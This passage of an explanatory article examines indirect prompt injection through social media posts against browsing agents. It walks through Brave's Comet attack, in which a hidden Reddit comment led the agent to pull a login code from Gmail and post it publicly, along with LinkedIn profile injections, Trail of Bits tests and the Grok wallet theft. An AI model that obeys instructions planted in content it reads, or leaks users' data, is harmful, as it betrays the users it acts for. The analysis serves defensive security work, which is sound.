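# Social media posts as a route for indirect prompt injection against browsing agents

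## How can a stranger's post give orders to a browsing agent?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model by someone who has no access to that software. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or some other text that the model will later read for somebody else, and the model follows them as if its user had typed them. Anyone with a social media account can post a comment containing such instructions.

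The attacker's gain depends on what the software can do, and browsing agents can do a lot. A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing, posting and calling other programs. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are commercial examples. People ask such agents to summarize long threads, sort customer complaints or monitor what the public writes about a brand. These tasks all involve reading user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments, reviews and profiles written by a site's users rather than its owner.

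### The agent loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. The user types a task once, at the start. A program around the model then converts the current web page into text, or takes a screenshot of it, and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text and images from which the model produces its next output. The model returns one or more actions, such as opening an address, clicking a button, typing text or finishing. The program carries out these actions in a browser, captures the resulting page and sends it back to the model. In the version described in OpenAI's technical guide *Computer use*, the loop repeats until the model stops returning actions.

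Suppose a user asks for a summary of a thread with two hundred comments. On the first pass, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the top of the thread. The model outputs a command to scroll. On the second pass, the context holds all of that, a record of the scroll and the next thirty comments. Earlier material tends to stay in the context. For example, the model behind OpenAI's *computer using agent* uses past screenshots and actions to choose its next step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, call this record the interaction history and point out that data from one website can remain in it after the agent moves to another.

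When the model picks an action, the user's one sentence may sit among thousands of words written by strangers. Screenshots carry the same risk because the model reads the words in them too. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reports an injection that reached Comet this way. A person can disregard a chatbot's bad answer, but when a browsing agent follows a bad instruction, the resulting click takes effect at once unless the developer has added a confirmation step.

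### Why the model has no reliable mark for instructions

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C wrote it because many security professionals were treating prompt injection as a familiar problem.

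In SQL injection, a familiar kind of injection attack, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation. It summarizes a comment through the same process by which it would follow an order in that comment. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely preventable, and advises designers to plan for the remaining risk.

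Developers try to separate instructions from information by wrapping each part of the context in role tags, which record whether the text came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool such as the browser. They train the model to obey the user's text and treat text from tools as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only how the tags changed the activations.

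They then applied the classifier to 200 real conversations, after moving the users' messages into tool tags. If the model relied on the tags, the classifier should have identified those messages as tool text. Across four models, it instead gave 76 to 88 percent to "user" and never more than 20 percent to "tool", so text that sounded like a user's registered as user text despite the tool tags.

Agents also tend to obey the commands they misread in this way. In 1,000 further trials, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarize web pages containing a command to send a secret file to an outside server, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The agent sent the file in 2 percent of trials where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and in 70 percent where it rated the command most like user text. The four models in the classifier tests had between 20 and 120 billion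 parameters, and the team leaves larger ones to future work. In a separate experiment with plain injected commands, most models sent the file in at most 2 percent of attempts, though one small model sent it in 26 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on known attacks. If they are right, a new attack may not trigger it.

The same difficulty affects rules a developer writes for the agent. OpenAI advises developers to count only direct instructions from the user as permission, and to treat page text, emails and chats as untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer vouches for. The rule is right, but if it appears only in the agent's prompt, it is more text in the same context, and the model may or may not give it priority over a comment further down. Some designs therefore keep the comment away from the acting model and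 give it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only restricted answers.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user attacks the developer, for instance by typing a message into a chatbot to try to make it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, knowing that the recruiter's software will pass the document to a language model for scoring. The recruiter neither typed nor sees anything unusual.

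The software developer Simon Willison, who popularized the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named this mixing of trusted and untrusted text after SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many developers now take the term to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to produce something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection can only embarrass the model's vendor, so they leave their own users exposed.

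Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and gave the first systematic account of it. Their central comparison is that when an application feeds a model text from the web, processing that text is like running a stranger's code. They sorted the attacks by how the text arrives. It can sit in a public place until a search or page summary retrieves it, it can come by email, or a user can unknowingly paste it in. Their examples of public places already include social media posts.

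Greshake and colleagues sorted the attacks by harm, from data theft and fraud to false summaries and software that stops working, and demonstrated several against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. They observed that the attacker often need not script the steps, because a model given only a goal may work out the rest. This applies even more to today's agents. The demonstrations were qualitative, showing that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed. Most products at the time could do little beyond searching and answering, and Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models acted more independently.

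### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

Web browsers have long defended against hostile pages with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading pages that belong to another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. If a user has a malicious site open in one tab and their bank's site in the next, the malicious site cannot read the balance or take the cookies that keep the user signed in.

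The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy a bank balance and paste it into a forum, because the browser treats that as the user's own decision. The browser treats a browsing agent's actions the same way. The agent can read one page, remember what was there and type it into another. Every request it makes carries the user's cookies, so each website treats it as the signed-in customer. The policy doesn't block any of this because no script has crossed from one origin to another.

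Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. In Norm Hardy's original case, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let callers name the output file. A caller who entered the billing file's name could therefore make the compiler overwrite it. A browsing agent's authority comes from the user's session, and its target can come from a web page.

Hossen tested this arrangement with agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to read a page of work notes, to which Hossen had added a short instruction. In all 73 attack runs without a defense, they took an action the user had not authorized, either approving a third party's access to the user's account or registering an outside address to receive the account's billing events. When a harmless note replaced the instruction, none of 92 runs produced such a request. The test site did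 not require a second login or extra confirmation, and the injected instruction fitted the surrounding work. The results are therefore good evidence that the mechanism works, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often the attack would succeed on sites with more safeguards.

Products differ in how much they let the agent access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven in early 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They stole data across origins using ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, and found the preconditions for such a theft in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their assistants less access, which also limited the useful work they could do. The researchers conclude that in the permissive products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They tested what an agent can access once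 an injection succeeds. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison attributes the risk of data theft to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an injected instruction, look up the user's secrets and send them to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

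It is difficult to keep a browsing agent from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The user's logins give it access to private data, and almost any web page contains untrusted content. Blocking outgoing data is hard because opening an address, loading an image or filling in a form can each carry information to an attacker. On a social network, a single thread may both deliver the instructions and receive the stolen data, since the agent reads the comments and can also reply to them. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes an attack that Brave's researchers demonstrated on Comet, in which the agent posted the stolen login code as a reply to the Reddit comment that had asked for it. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the particular route the data took, which leaves the model as likely to follow injected instructions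 as before.

The three conditions cover only data theft. An agent without access to any secret can still follow a stranger's instruction to post, buy or delete something, and an agent that can only write summaries can still be made to write a false one. The unauthorized approvals in Hossen's experiment did not require any private data to leave the account.

### What a post offers that a hostile website does not

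An attacker who posts a comment on a social media site needs an account but doesn't have to draw the agent there. The site already has an audience, and users deliberately send their agents to it because they know and trust the site. An attacker who uses their own website controls everything on it but has to get the agent to visit, which can mean raising the site's search ranking or luring the user with a link. A browser or an employer may also block the domain once its purpose is known.

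That trust is in the site as a whole, but the danger comes from individual authors, and several ordinary precautions don't distinguish between them. OpenAI recommends that developers keep a list of permitted domains and block the rest. This keeps out unknown hostile websites, but a list that includes Reddit admits every Reddit commenter. Separating content by origin doesn't help either, since a stranger's comment normally has the same origin as the site's menus and the user's own posts. Social networks do remove scripts from what people submit, because a script in a comment would run with the site's authority in every reader's browser. But an injected instruction can be plain prose, which removing scripts leaves in place.

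A commenter has less control than a site's owner, because a commenter can't change the rest of the page and a moderator may delete the comment. Wang and colleagues tested attackers in both positions on imitation pages they built. The agent first handled private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then did a harmless task on a second site that contained an injected instruction. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote the exact private data into the second page. ChatGPT Atlas did so in 29 of 30 runs on an imitation Google Form, which the attacker owned. It did so in 20 of 30 runs on imitation Reddit pages and 19 of 30 on imitation X pages, where the attacker could only post.

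When the researchers removed the injected text from the second page, they saw no such leaks. The gap between the form and the social pages may be due less to who owns the page than to agents' tendency to fill in forms, and thirty runs per site is a small sample. Still, an attacker who controlled only a post could extract the data in nearly two out of three runs.

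## Which agents read public posts, and what can each be made to do?

The worst a hostile post can do depends on which private data the software reading it can reach and which actions that software can take. ChatGPT Atlas could copy private data from a bank's page into a Reddit page because its user had given it access to both. Much of the software that reads public posts has far less access, and some has no browser.

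Five common kinds of agent read public posts, profiles or reviews. Their usual reach is as follows, though individual products vary.

| Kind of agent | What it reads | Private data within reach | What it can do | Worst result of obeying a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread or timeline summarizer | Posts and comments | None on its own; the user's signed-in accounts if it is part of a browsing agent | Write a summary; in a browser, also click, type and post | A false summary; in a browser, theft of data or an unwanted action |
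| Complaint triage | Complaints and support tickets | Ticket history, sometimes customer records | Label, route and answer complaints, sometimes pay refunds | A wrongful payment or another customer's data in a reply |
| Brand monitoring | Every public mention of a company | The client's search terms and earlier reports | Score sentiment, write reports, send alerts | A false alarm, or a real problem that goes unreported |
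| Public reply bot | Posts that mention it or its topic | Its own hidden instructions and anything its owner connects | Post under its owner's name | An offensive or false public statement |
| Recruiting tool | Profiles and résumés | Recruiters' notes and other applicants' files | Rank applicants, write and send messages | An undeserved ranking, or private notes sent to an applicant |

How dangerous a summarizer is depends on which tools it can use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that summarizes the pros and cons in customer reviews and has no tools. A hostile review can make it praise one product or criticize another, but cannot make it buy anything. When Comet or Atlas summarizes the same reviews, the model that writes the summary also controls a browser in which the user is signed in.

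A brand-monitoring agent collects what the public writes about a company, so it reads text from many strangers. It may only write reports, but people act on them. A report of public anger that doesn't exist could lead a company to withdraw an advertisement, and a falsely calm report could hide a product fault. An injected instruction changes one score among thousands if the model scores each post separately, but a single post can change the overall verdict if the model judges a batch of posts together.

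Public reply bots often publish without anyone checking the text first. An attack can do more than produce harmful text if other software responds to what the bot posts or controls. For example, posts on X caused money to be transferred out of a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok.

Recruiting tools read text written by people with an obvious motive to influence the tools. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name Greenhouse and Lever as commercial systems that use AI to help filter applicants. They searched 196,682 résumés from the hiring-software company hireEZ and found deliberately hidden text in about 1 percent. In more than nine in ten of those résumés, the hidden text was only extra material such as lists of skills, a trick that also works on older keyword-matching software. Their percentages imply that roughly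 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the model.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested subtle self-promotion that added no qualifications. Such self-promotion reliably raised an applicant's rank when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants tried it, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

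### One hostile complaint, three triage agents

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an agent to sort the complaints people post on its social media page. One post describes a broken table but also contains injected instructions to mark the complaint as urgent, promise and pay a full refund, and include another customer's address in the reply.

If the agent can only choose a label from a fixed list and no other program acts on that label, the worst outcome is a wrong label, which moves the complaint ahead of others and wastes some staff time. The other instructions have no effect, since a label cannot contain an address or move money. But if a payment system issues a refund whenever it finds the label "refund approved", an agent that can attach that label can in effect issue refunds.

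If the agent can also draft a reply, the attacker can influence what it says in the retailer's name. The reply may promise a refund that nobody has approved. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes two similar tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue credit, so a reply that confirms it is false. In the other, the agent must write a status update on a ticket where the customer has commented that an employee agreed to a full refund. An employee who reviews the retailer's drafts can catch a false promise if they check it against the records. The agent can't reveal the other customer's address if it has never had access to it.

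An agent that can read account records and issue refunds can carry out all the instructions. It can look up the address, publish it in a reply, and refund a table that the attacker never bought. The attacker can then post again under another name. *Design Patterns* suggests letting a customer service bot open only the account of the customer in the conversation. This is harder with public complaints because the person who wrote the post has not logged in to the retailer's website, so the retailer must first establish which customer, if any, wrote it.

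*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that worked on a simulated airline's support desk and could make payments. One ticket asked about a fare and also contained a blunt order to issue a $500 travel credit. No agent issued the credit in any of 144 attempts, including 24 by agents built without the airline's rule against such instructions. But in 80 of the 141 recorded conversations, the agent did not flag the order to anyone, so staff would have found no mention of an attempted attack. The agent mentioned the order to the customer in 4 of the other conversations and recorded it only in an internal comment in 57.

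The agents did much worse with an ordinary request, paying in 27 of 36 attempts when a customer politely asked for compensation that the airline's rules did not allow. Most of the agents that paid had the relevant rule in their files and misapplied it. The tickets came from simulated customers, not public posts, and the score of zero is for one very obvious attack. Even so, a company that let such an agent issue refunds would lose money without any injection.

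### Distorted reports, unauthorized actions and data leaks

The furniture example involves three harms: a distorted report (the wrong label), an unauthorized action (the refund), and a data leak (the address in the reply). A company can prevent leaks by keeping private data away from the agent, and unauthorized actions by giving it no tools. Neither measure prevents distortion, because an agent that only reads posts and reports on them can still give a false report.

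Distortion is also the hardest of these harms to notice. A refund appears in the company's accounts, and a leaked address appears in a message that somebody may read, but a distorted summary looks like any other summary. People ask for summaries to avoid reading the posts, so they have nothing to compare the result with. A distorted sentiment score is also hard to spot because it has no obvious correct value.

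Research on AI-written reviews of scientific papers suggests that a manipulated review may read much like an honest one. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a test in which 1,441 papers contained an added instruction to review them favorably. The average rating rose by about 0.35, to 7.21, while the topics of the listed strengths and weaknesses stayed almost the same. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) similarly reports clear changes in most models' ratings but little effect on their summaries. An editor who read only the text would have had little reason to doubt the rating. Scientific papers are very different from social media posts, so the effect may differ in size for posts.

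Text optimized by computer can cause larger distortions. In *ObliInjection* (2025), such text determined the verdict of an Amazon review summary in at least 97.7 percent of tests. Zhang and colleagues found none in the résumés they studied, which suggests that applicants are not yet using it.

Sometimes the person harmed is not the one using the agent. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a result from StakeBench, a benchmark published in June 2026, in which the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation but a competing seller lost out. Such a shopper has no reason to complain, and the seller never sees the conversation. Having the model cite the reviews behind its claims only partly helps because, as *Design Patterns* notes, citations may support the choice of one product without explaining why the model passed over another.

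### The remoteli.io bot and the LinkedIn profiles

In September 2022, the remote-jobs site Remoteli.io ran a Twitter bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that replied to tweets with cheerful remarks about remote work. Users found they could make it say almost anything. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people tried this before the bot shut down. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison recorded one reply that threatened to overthrow the president and another that disclosed the bot's instructions.

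The two accounts differ on which tweets the bot answered. Ars Technica says it responded to tweets directed to it. In that case the pranksters were users attacking the bot's owner, which makes this a direct injection. Willison says it responded to any mention of "remote work". If so, the bot was picking up strangers' posts by topic, much as a brand-monitoring agent does, and the case is closer to an indirect injection. Either way, the replies appeared in public under the company's name. Neither account mentions customer data or any ability to do more than tweet, so the damage seems to have been limited to embarrassment.

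The LinkedIn cases are clearly indirect, because the people who wrote the instructions never used the software that followed them. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to a LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe in its message. The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* (2025) reports that Mattis then received a recruiter's email containing a flan recipe. Mattis said the recruiter had confirmed the email was genuine and had probably found the email address somewhere other than LinkedIn. The article also quotes a second user, whom recruitment agencies had addressed as "Wintermute" after a similar trick.

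The evidence for these cases comes from the people who planted the instructions. Agarwal (2025), in *Can humans outsmart AI?*, also draws on screenshots that Mattis shared, and The Daily Dot does not identify the recruiter's software. A later case, in Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*, adds some support. A recruiting message, mostly in Old English, addressed a software developer as "My Lord", as the developer's profile had requested. The evidence is again a screenshot, but a recruiter is unlikely to have written such a message by hand.

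A recipe is harmless, but these messages went to the person who had planted the instruction. If a recruiting tool can also read a recruiter's private notes or other applicants' files, its message can include that information. The tool would then meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, since it could send the data to the attacker through the recruiter's email.

### The Instagram accounts taken through Meta's support assistant

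In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, apparently without planting anything in a post. Meta had announced the assistant in March to resolve account problems and help take down impersonators, according to Tangermann's *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code that let the attacker reset the password. Around the time instructions for the attack began circulating on Telegram, hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

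In a filing listed among the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected and dated the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. The true number may be lower. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a letter that its count for that state was an upper bound, because the accounts' owners may have made some of the logins. The count covers people who had not turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The hackers also said their method failed on accounts with this protection.

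Meta's letter, *Incident Notification* (2026), says that the assistant "functioned as intended". It attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which didn't check that the email address given in a reset request matched the one on the account. By contrast, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot. Both descriptions can be true, because the assistant went along with the attacker's request and the code that should have caught the wrong address let it through.

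The attacker was the assistant's own user and made the request in the chat, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. It may not have been a prompt injection at all, because the assistant's job was to help people regain access to their accounts. A filter that searched posts for injected instructions would not have caught it. Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks and said it would fix the email check before bringing the assistant back. Once fixed, the check would also block the same request from a public post, because it does not depend on what anyone tells the model.

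## What happened when Perplexity's Comet summarized a Reddit thread?

In August 2025, the browser company Brave published an attack on Perplexity's Comet that required only a comment on Reddit. The attack worked when a user asked Comet to summarize the thread, whereas the attackers who took over Instagram accounts typed their requests to Meta's assistant themselves. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw while the company was comparing existing products with an agent it was building into its own assistant, Leo.

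### From the summary button to a published login code

In Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's demonstration, a user opens a Reddit post. One comment contains injected instructions behind a spoiler tag, a Reddit feature that covers text until a reader clicks it. The user clicks Comet's button for summarizing the current page and does nothing else.

Comet's assistant reads the covered text along with the rest of the page and treats it as a request. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address. It then starts a login with that address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time code that works as a password. Because the user is already signed in to Gmail, the assistant can open the mailbox and read the code. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker can read them and take over the Perplexity account.

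One-time codes usually expire within minutes, so a real attacker would have to watch the thread closely. Access to Gmail is more worrying than the loss of a Perplexity account, because an assistant that can fetch one code from a mailbox can probably read the rest of the mail too, including password resets for other services.

Brave's researchers staged the attack themselves as a proof of concept, and they report no theft from a real user. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but they don't say how often it worked.

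### The design decisions that let it through

Comet sent its model part of the page, including a stranger's comment, without separating that text from the user's request for a summary.

Perplexity had also given the summary button the full agent's powers. Summarizing a public thread only requires reading one page, but Comet's assistant could open other websites using the user's logins, bypassing the same-origin policy.

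Comet never asked the user for confirmation. A user expecting a summary would have had good reason to refuse a request to start a login or post a reply in their name.

Comet could also post on the site it was reading, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive the stolen data. Without the ability to reply, Comet could still have sent the data out in other ways.

### The incomplete fixes

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on July 27 and made a first fix, but Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. On August 11, Brave gave notice that it would publish. Its last test before publication, on August 13, suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published the details on August 20. Later testing showed that Perplexity had not fully fixed the flaw, so Brave reported it again.

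PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." The spokesperson also said that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair and had a robust bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Brave's post still includes the correction about the incomplete fix and doesn't mention a later successful one. Perplexity may have repaired the flaw since, but PPC Land notes that the company had not said publicly which problems it had solved and which remained.

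Perplexity already knew that asking Comet to summarize a page could expose a user's Gmail messages. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the assistant before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several exploits from that audit, one of which the firm filmed in April 2025. In each, a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's emails to the attacker's server.

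Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Yet in July Brave again got the assistant to reach Gmail after a request for a summary, this time using only a comment on someone else's website. One likely explanation is that Perplexity had blocked the particular exploits but still let the assistant open a mailbox during a summary.

### Brave's four recommendations

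Chaikin and Kaul Sahib made four recommendations to browser makers:

1. Separate the user's instructions from the website's content when sending them to the model, and always treat the content as untrusted.
2. Independently check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for.
3. Require the user to confirm actions that affect security or privacy, such as sending an email.
4. Isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and keep its permissions to a minimum, so that nobody ends up in the more powerful mode by accident.

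The first recommendation is the hardest to carry out. In a note on the post by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, Willison objected that nobody had yet demonstrated a convincing way to make a model tell the user's instructions apart from the page's content. Brave's advice partly allows for this by telling developers to treat the model's output as potentially unsafe once it has read an untrusted page.

An independent check would probably have caught the Reddit attack, because opening a mailbox has nothing to do with summarizing a thread. The check is harder when the request is broad. If a user asks an agent to deal with everything that needs a reply today, the user may want it to open the mailbox.

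Isolation offers the most protection to someone who only wants a summary. It limits the damage from a hostile comment to a false summary, and the user gives up almost nothing when the thread is public. But an agent that books flights or answers messages needs some of the user's logins, so isolation would limit what it could do.

Brave had a commercial reason to publicize a rival's flaws, and its post also promotes its own plans for secure AI browsing. That is reason to be cautious about any suggestion that Brave's product would be safer, but less reason to doubt the flaw itself, which Perplexity acknowledged and tried to fix within two days. Willison was skeptical of both companies and expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely.

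The recommendations seem to have had some influence. Brave's co-author, Sahib, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of them in ChatGPT Atlas. But Atlas still leaked private data in most of the test runs by Wang and colleagues.

### Screenshots and other browsers

In October 2025, Brave published further attacks, including one that used Comet's screenshot feature. A user takes a screenshot of a page and asks a question about it. The image contains instructions too faint for the user to notice, but Comet extracts the text and passes it to the model with the question, and the assistant follows the instructions. A filter that examines only a page's written text would miss them, and social media users post images as readily as comments.

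Another attack worked on Fellou, a competing AI browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted input. The user didn't have to request a summary, because Fellou sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page. Brave's researchers tested this on their own website. If Fellou treated comments the same way, an attacker would not need to hide the text with a spoiler tag or anything else.

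Brave also found an injection flaw in Opera Neon but at first withheld the details on request. It concluded that the problem was systemic to AI browsers and called agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" until browsers improved across the board. It had reported the Fellou flaw on August 20 and the Comet screenshot flaw on October 1, and published both on October 21. Willison pointed out that Brave's post did not make clear whether either company had fixed its browser.

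### Trail of Bits on missing isolation

Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) after attacking several agentic browsers. It does not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It attributes the attacks to inadequate isolation between four areas with different levels of trust: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet.

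The Comet attack moved data across these boundaries when a comment brought the attacker's text into the conversation, and the assistant then added the user's email address and login code and sent both to the attacker in a reply. Trail of Bits also describes data moving from the conversation back into the user's browsing. In one of its tests, a request for a summary led the agent to sign the user in to the attacker's account. A user who didn't notice might then enter private information there.

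In another test, the researchers used a text file shared on GitHub to get an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. They also arranged for the agent to give a harmless description of the file if the user asked for a summary, which would have hidden the manipulation.

In the test most relevant to social media, the researchers sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page or their latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them to the attacker. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could send them through Instagram's own chat. Trail of Bits warns that similar attacks can affect any website that displays other people's content, including X, LinkedIn, Reddit and Wikipedia.

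Its main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. If the list had one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it had two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

This rule would have stopped the Comet attack right after the assistant read the thread, because Perplexity's account page and Gmail are on different origins from Reddit. But it would still allow attacks that stay within one social network. In the Instagram attack, the hostile message, the private messages and the chat used to leak them can all be on the same origin. The rule would also block ordinary tasks that involve several websites, such as comparing prices at two shops. Trail of Bits says the idea needs more research.

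As a short-term measure, it suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies. The agent could then read public pages but would not be signed in anywhere. Users could sign in again when a task required it, though this would be less convenient.

### Comet since the disclosure

In late 2025 Perplexity released an update to Comet that shows users each step the assistant takes, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The assistant also asks permission before it logs in to a website or makes a purchase. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced the changes.

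The permission step might have interrupted the Reddit attack when the assistant started a login. It would protect less against an attack that only reads a mailbox the user is already signed in to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of commercial agents, nevertheless describes Comet as acting autonomously once a user has started a task, without the approval steps in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. This description may predate the update or reflect how few actions the update covers. The index also found no documented third-party testing of Comet, although Trail of Bits has since published its audit.

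Perplexity fixed a later flaw more firmly. In October 2025, the security company Zenity Labs reported that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet leak files from the user's computer. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could not open local files. Zenity confirmed on February 13, 2026, that the block worked. The block works regardless of what the model has read, but it protects only local files, not a mailbox on the web.

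Perplexity also improved its detection of injected text and let company administrators switch the agent off on sensitive websites, according to Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults*. An employer could use that setting to keep the agent out of webmail, which would have stopped the Reddit attack before the assistant could read the code.

Researchers continued to find weaknesses in 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported that Comet was exposed to theft between websites, but Perplexity declined the report, according to the University of Washington. The researchers also warned about agents that store what they read for later use. An agent might ignore a Reddit post telling it to publish the user's bank number on its next visit, but keep the instruction in memory and lose track of where it came from. The agent's safeguards might then no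 longer treat the instruction as a stranger's when it next visits.

In June, the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Comet and ChatGPT Atlas among the six, and *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that most vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

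Zenity presented attacks on Comet and four competing products at the Black Hat security conference in August. TIC's en la Web's *Los navegadores con IA no son más seguros que Internet Explorer* (2026) describes one attack that began with a link under a popular post on X and led ChatGPT Atlas to open the user's WhatsApp account and send the same message to every contact. The report is secondhand and the demonstration was staged, but like the Reddit attack, it combined a public post with an account on another website. According to Callahan's *PleaseFix* (2026), some vendors regarded the behavior Zenity exploited as intended.

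Comet remained on the market in late 2026. In September, Perplexity began charging credits for the feature that lets the assistant control the browser (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). Fewer users may therefore be running an assistant that can click and post, but the change did not make the agent itself safer. A class action followed in November, but it concerns privacy, not injection. The plaintiffs allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even with the relevant setting switched off (Slashdot, 2026, *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse*).

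## How did posts on X move money out of a wallet linked to Grok?

Security researchers staged the attacks on Comet, but on May 4, 2026, an X user stole cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on X. Grok publicly answered the attacker's message, and a trading bot called Bankrbot treated the answer as a payment order. The attacker therefore didn't need Grok's password or the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally authorizes payments.

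### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankrbot lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences in posts on X. Bankr, the service behind it, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account got one this way. A wallet holds tokens, which are units of value recorded on a public ledger called a blockchain.

ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that on March 7, 2025, an X user asked Grok to name a new token that Bankr's tool would create. Grok proposed "DebtReliefBot", or DRB, and Bankrbot issued the token. Other users then got Grok to launch 16 more tokens, hoping to profit from Grok's name, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). DRB reached a market value of more than $30 million, and the wallet linked to Grok collected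 more than $500,000 in trading fees.

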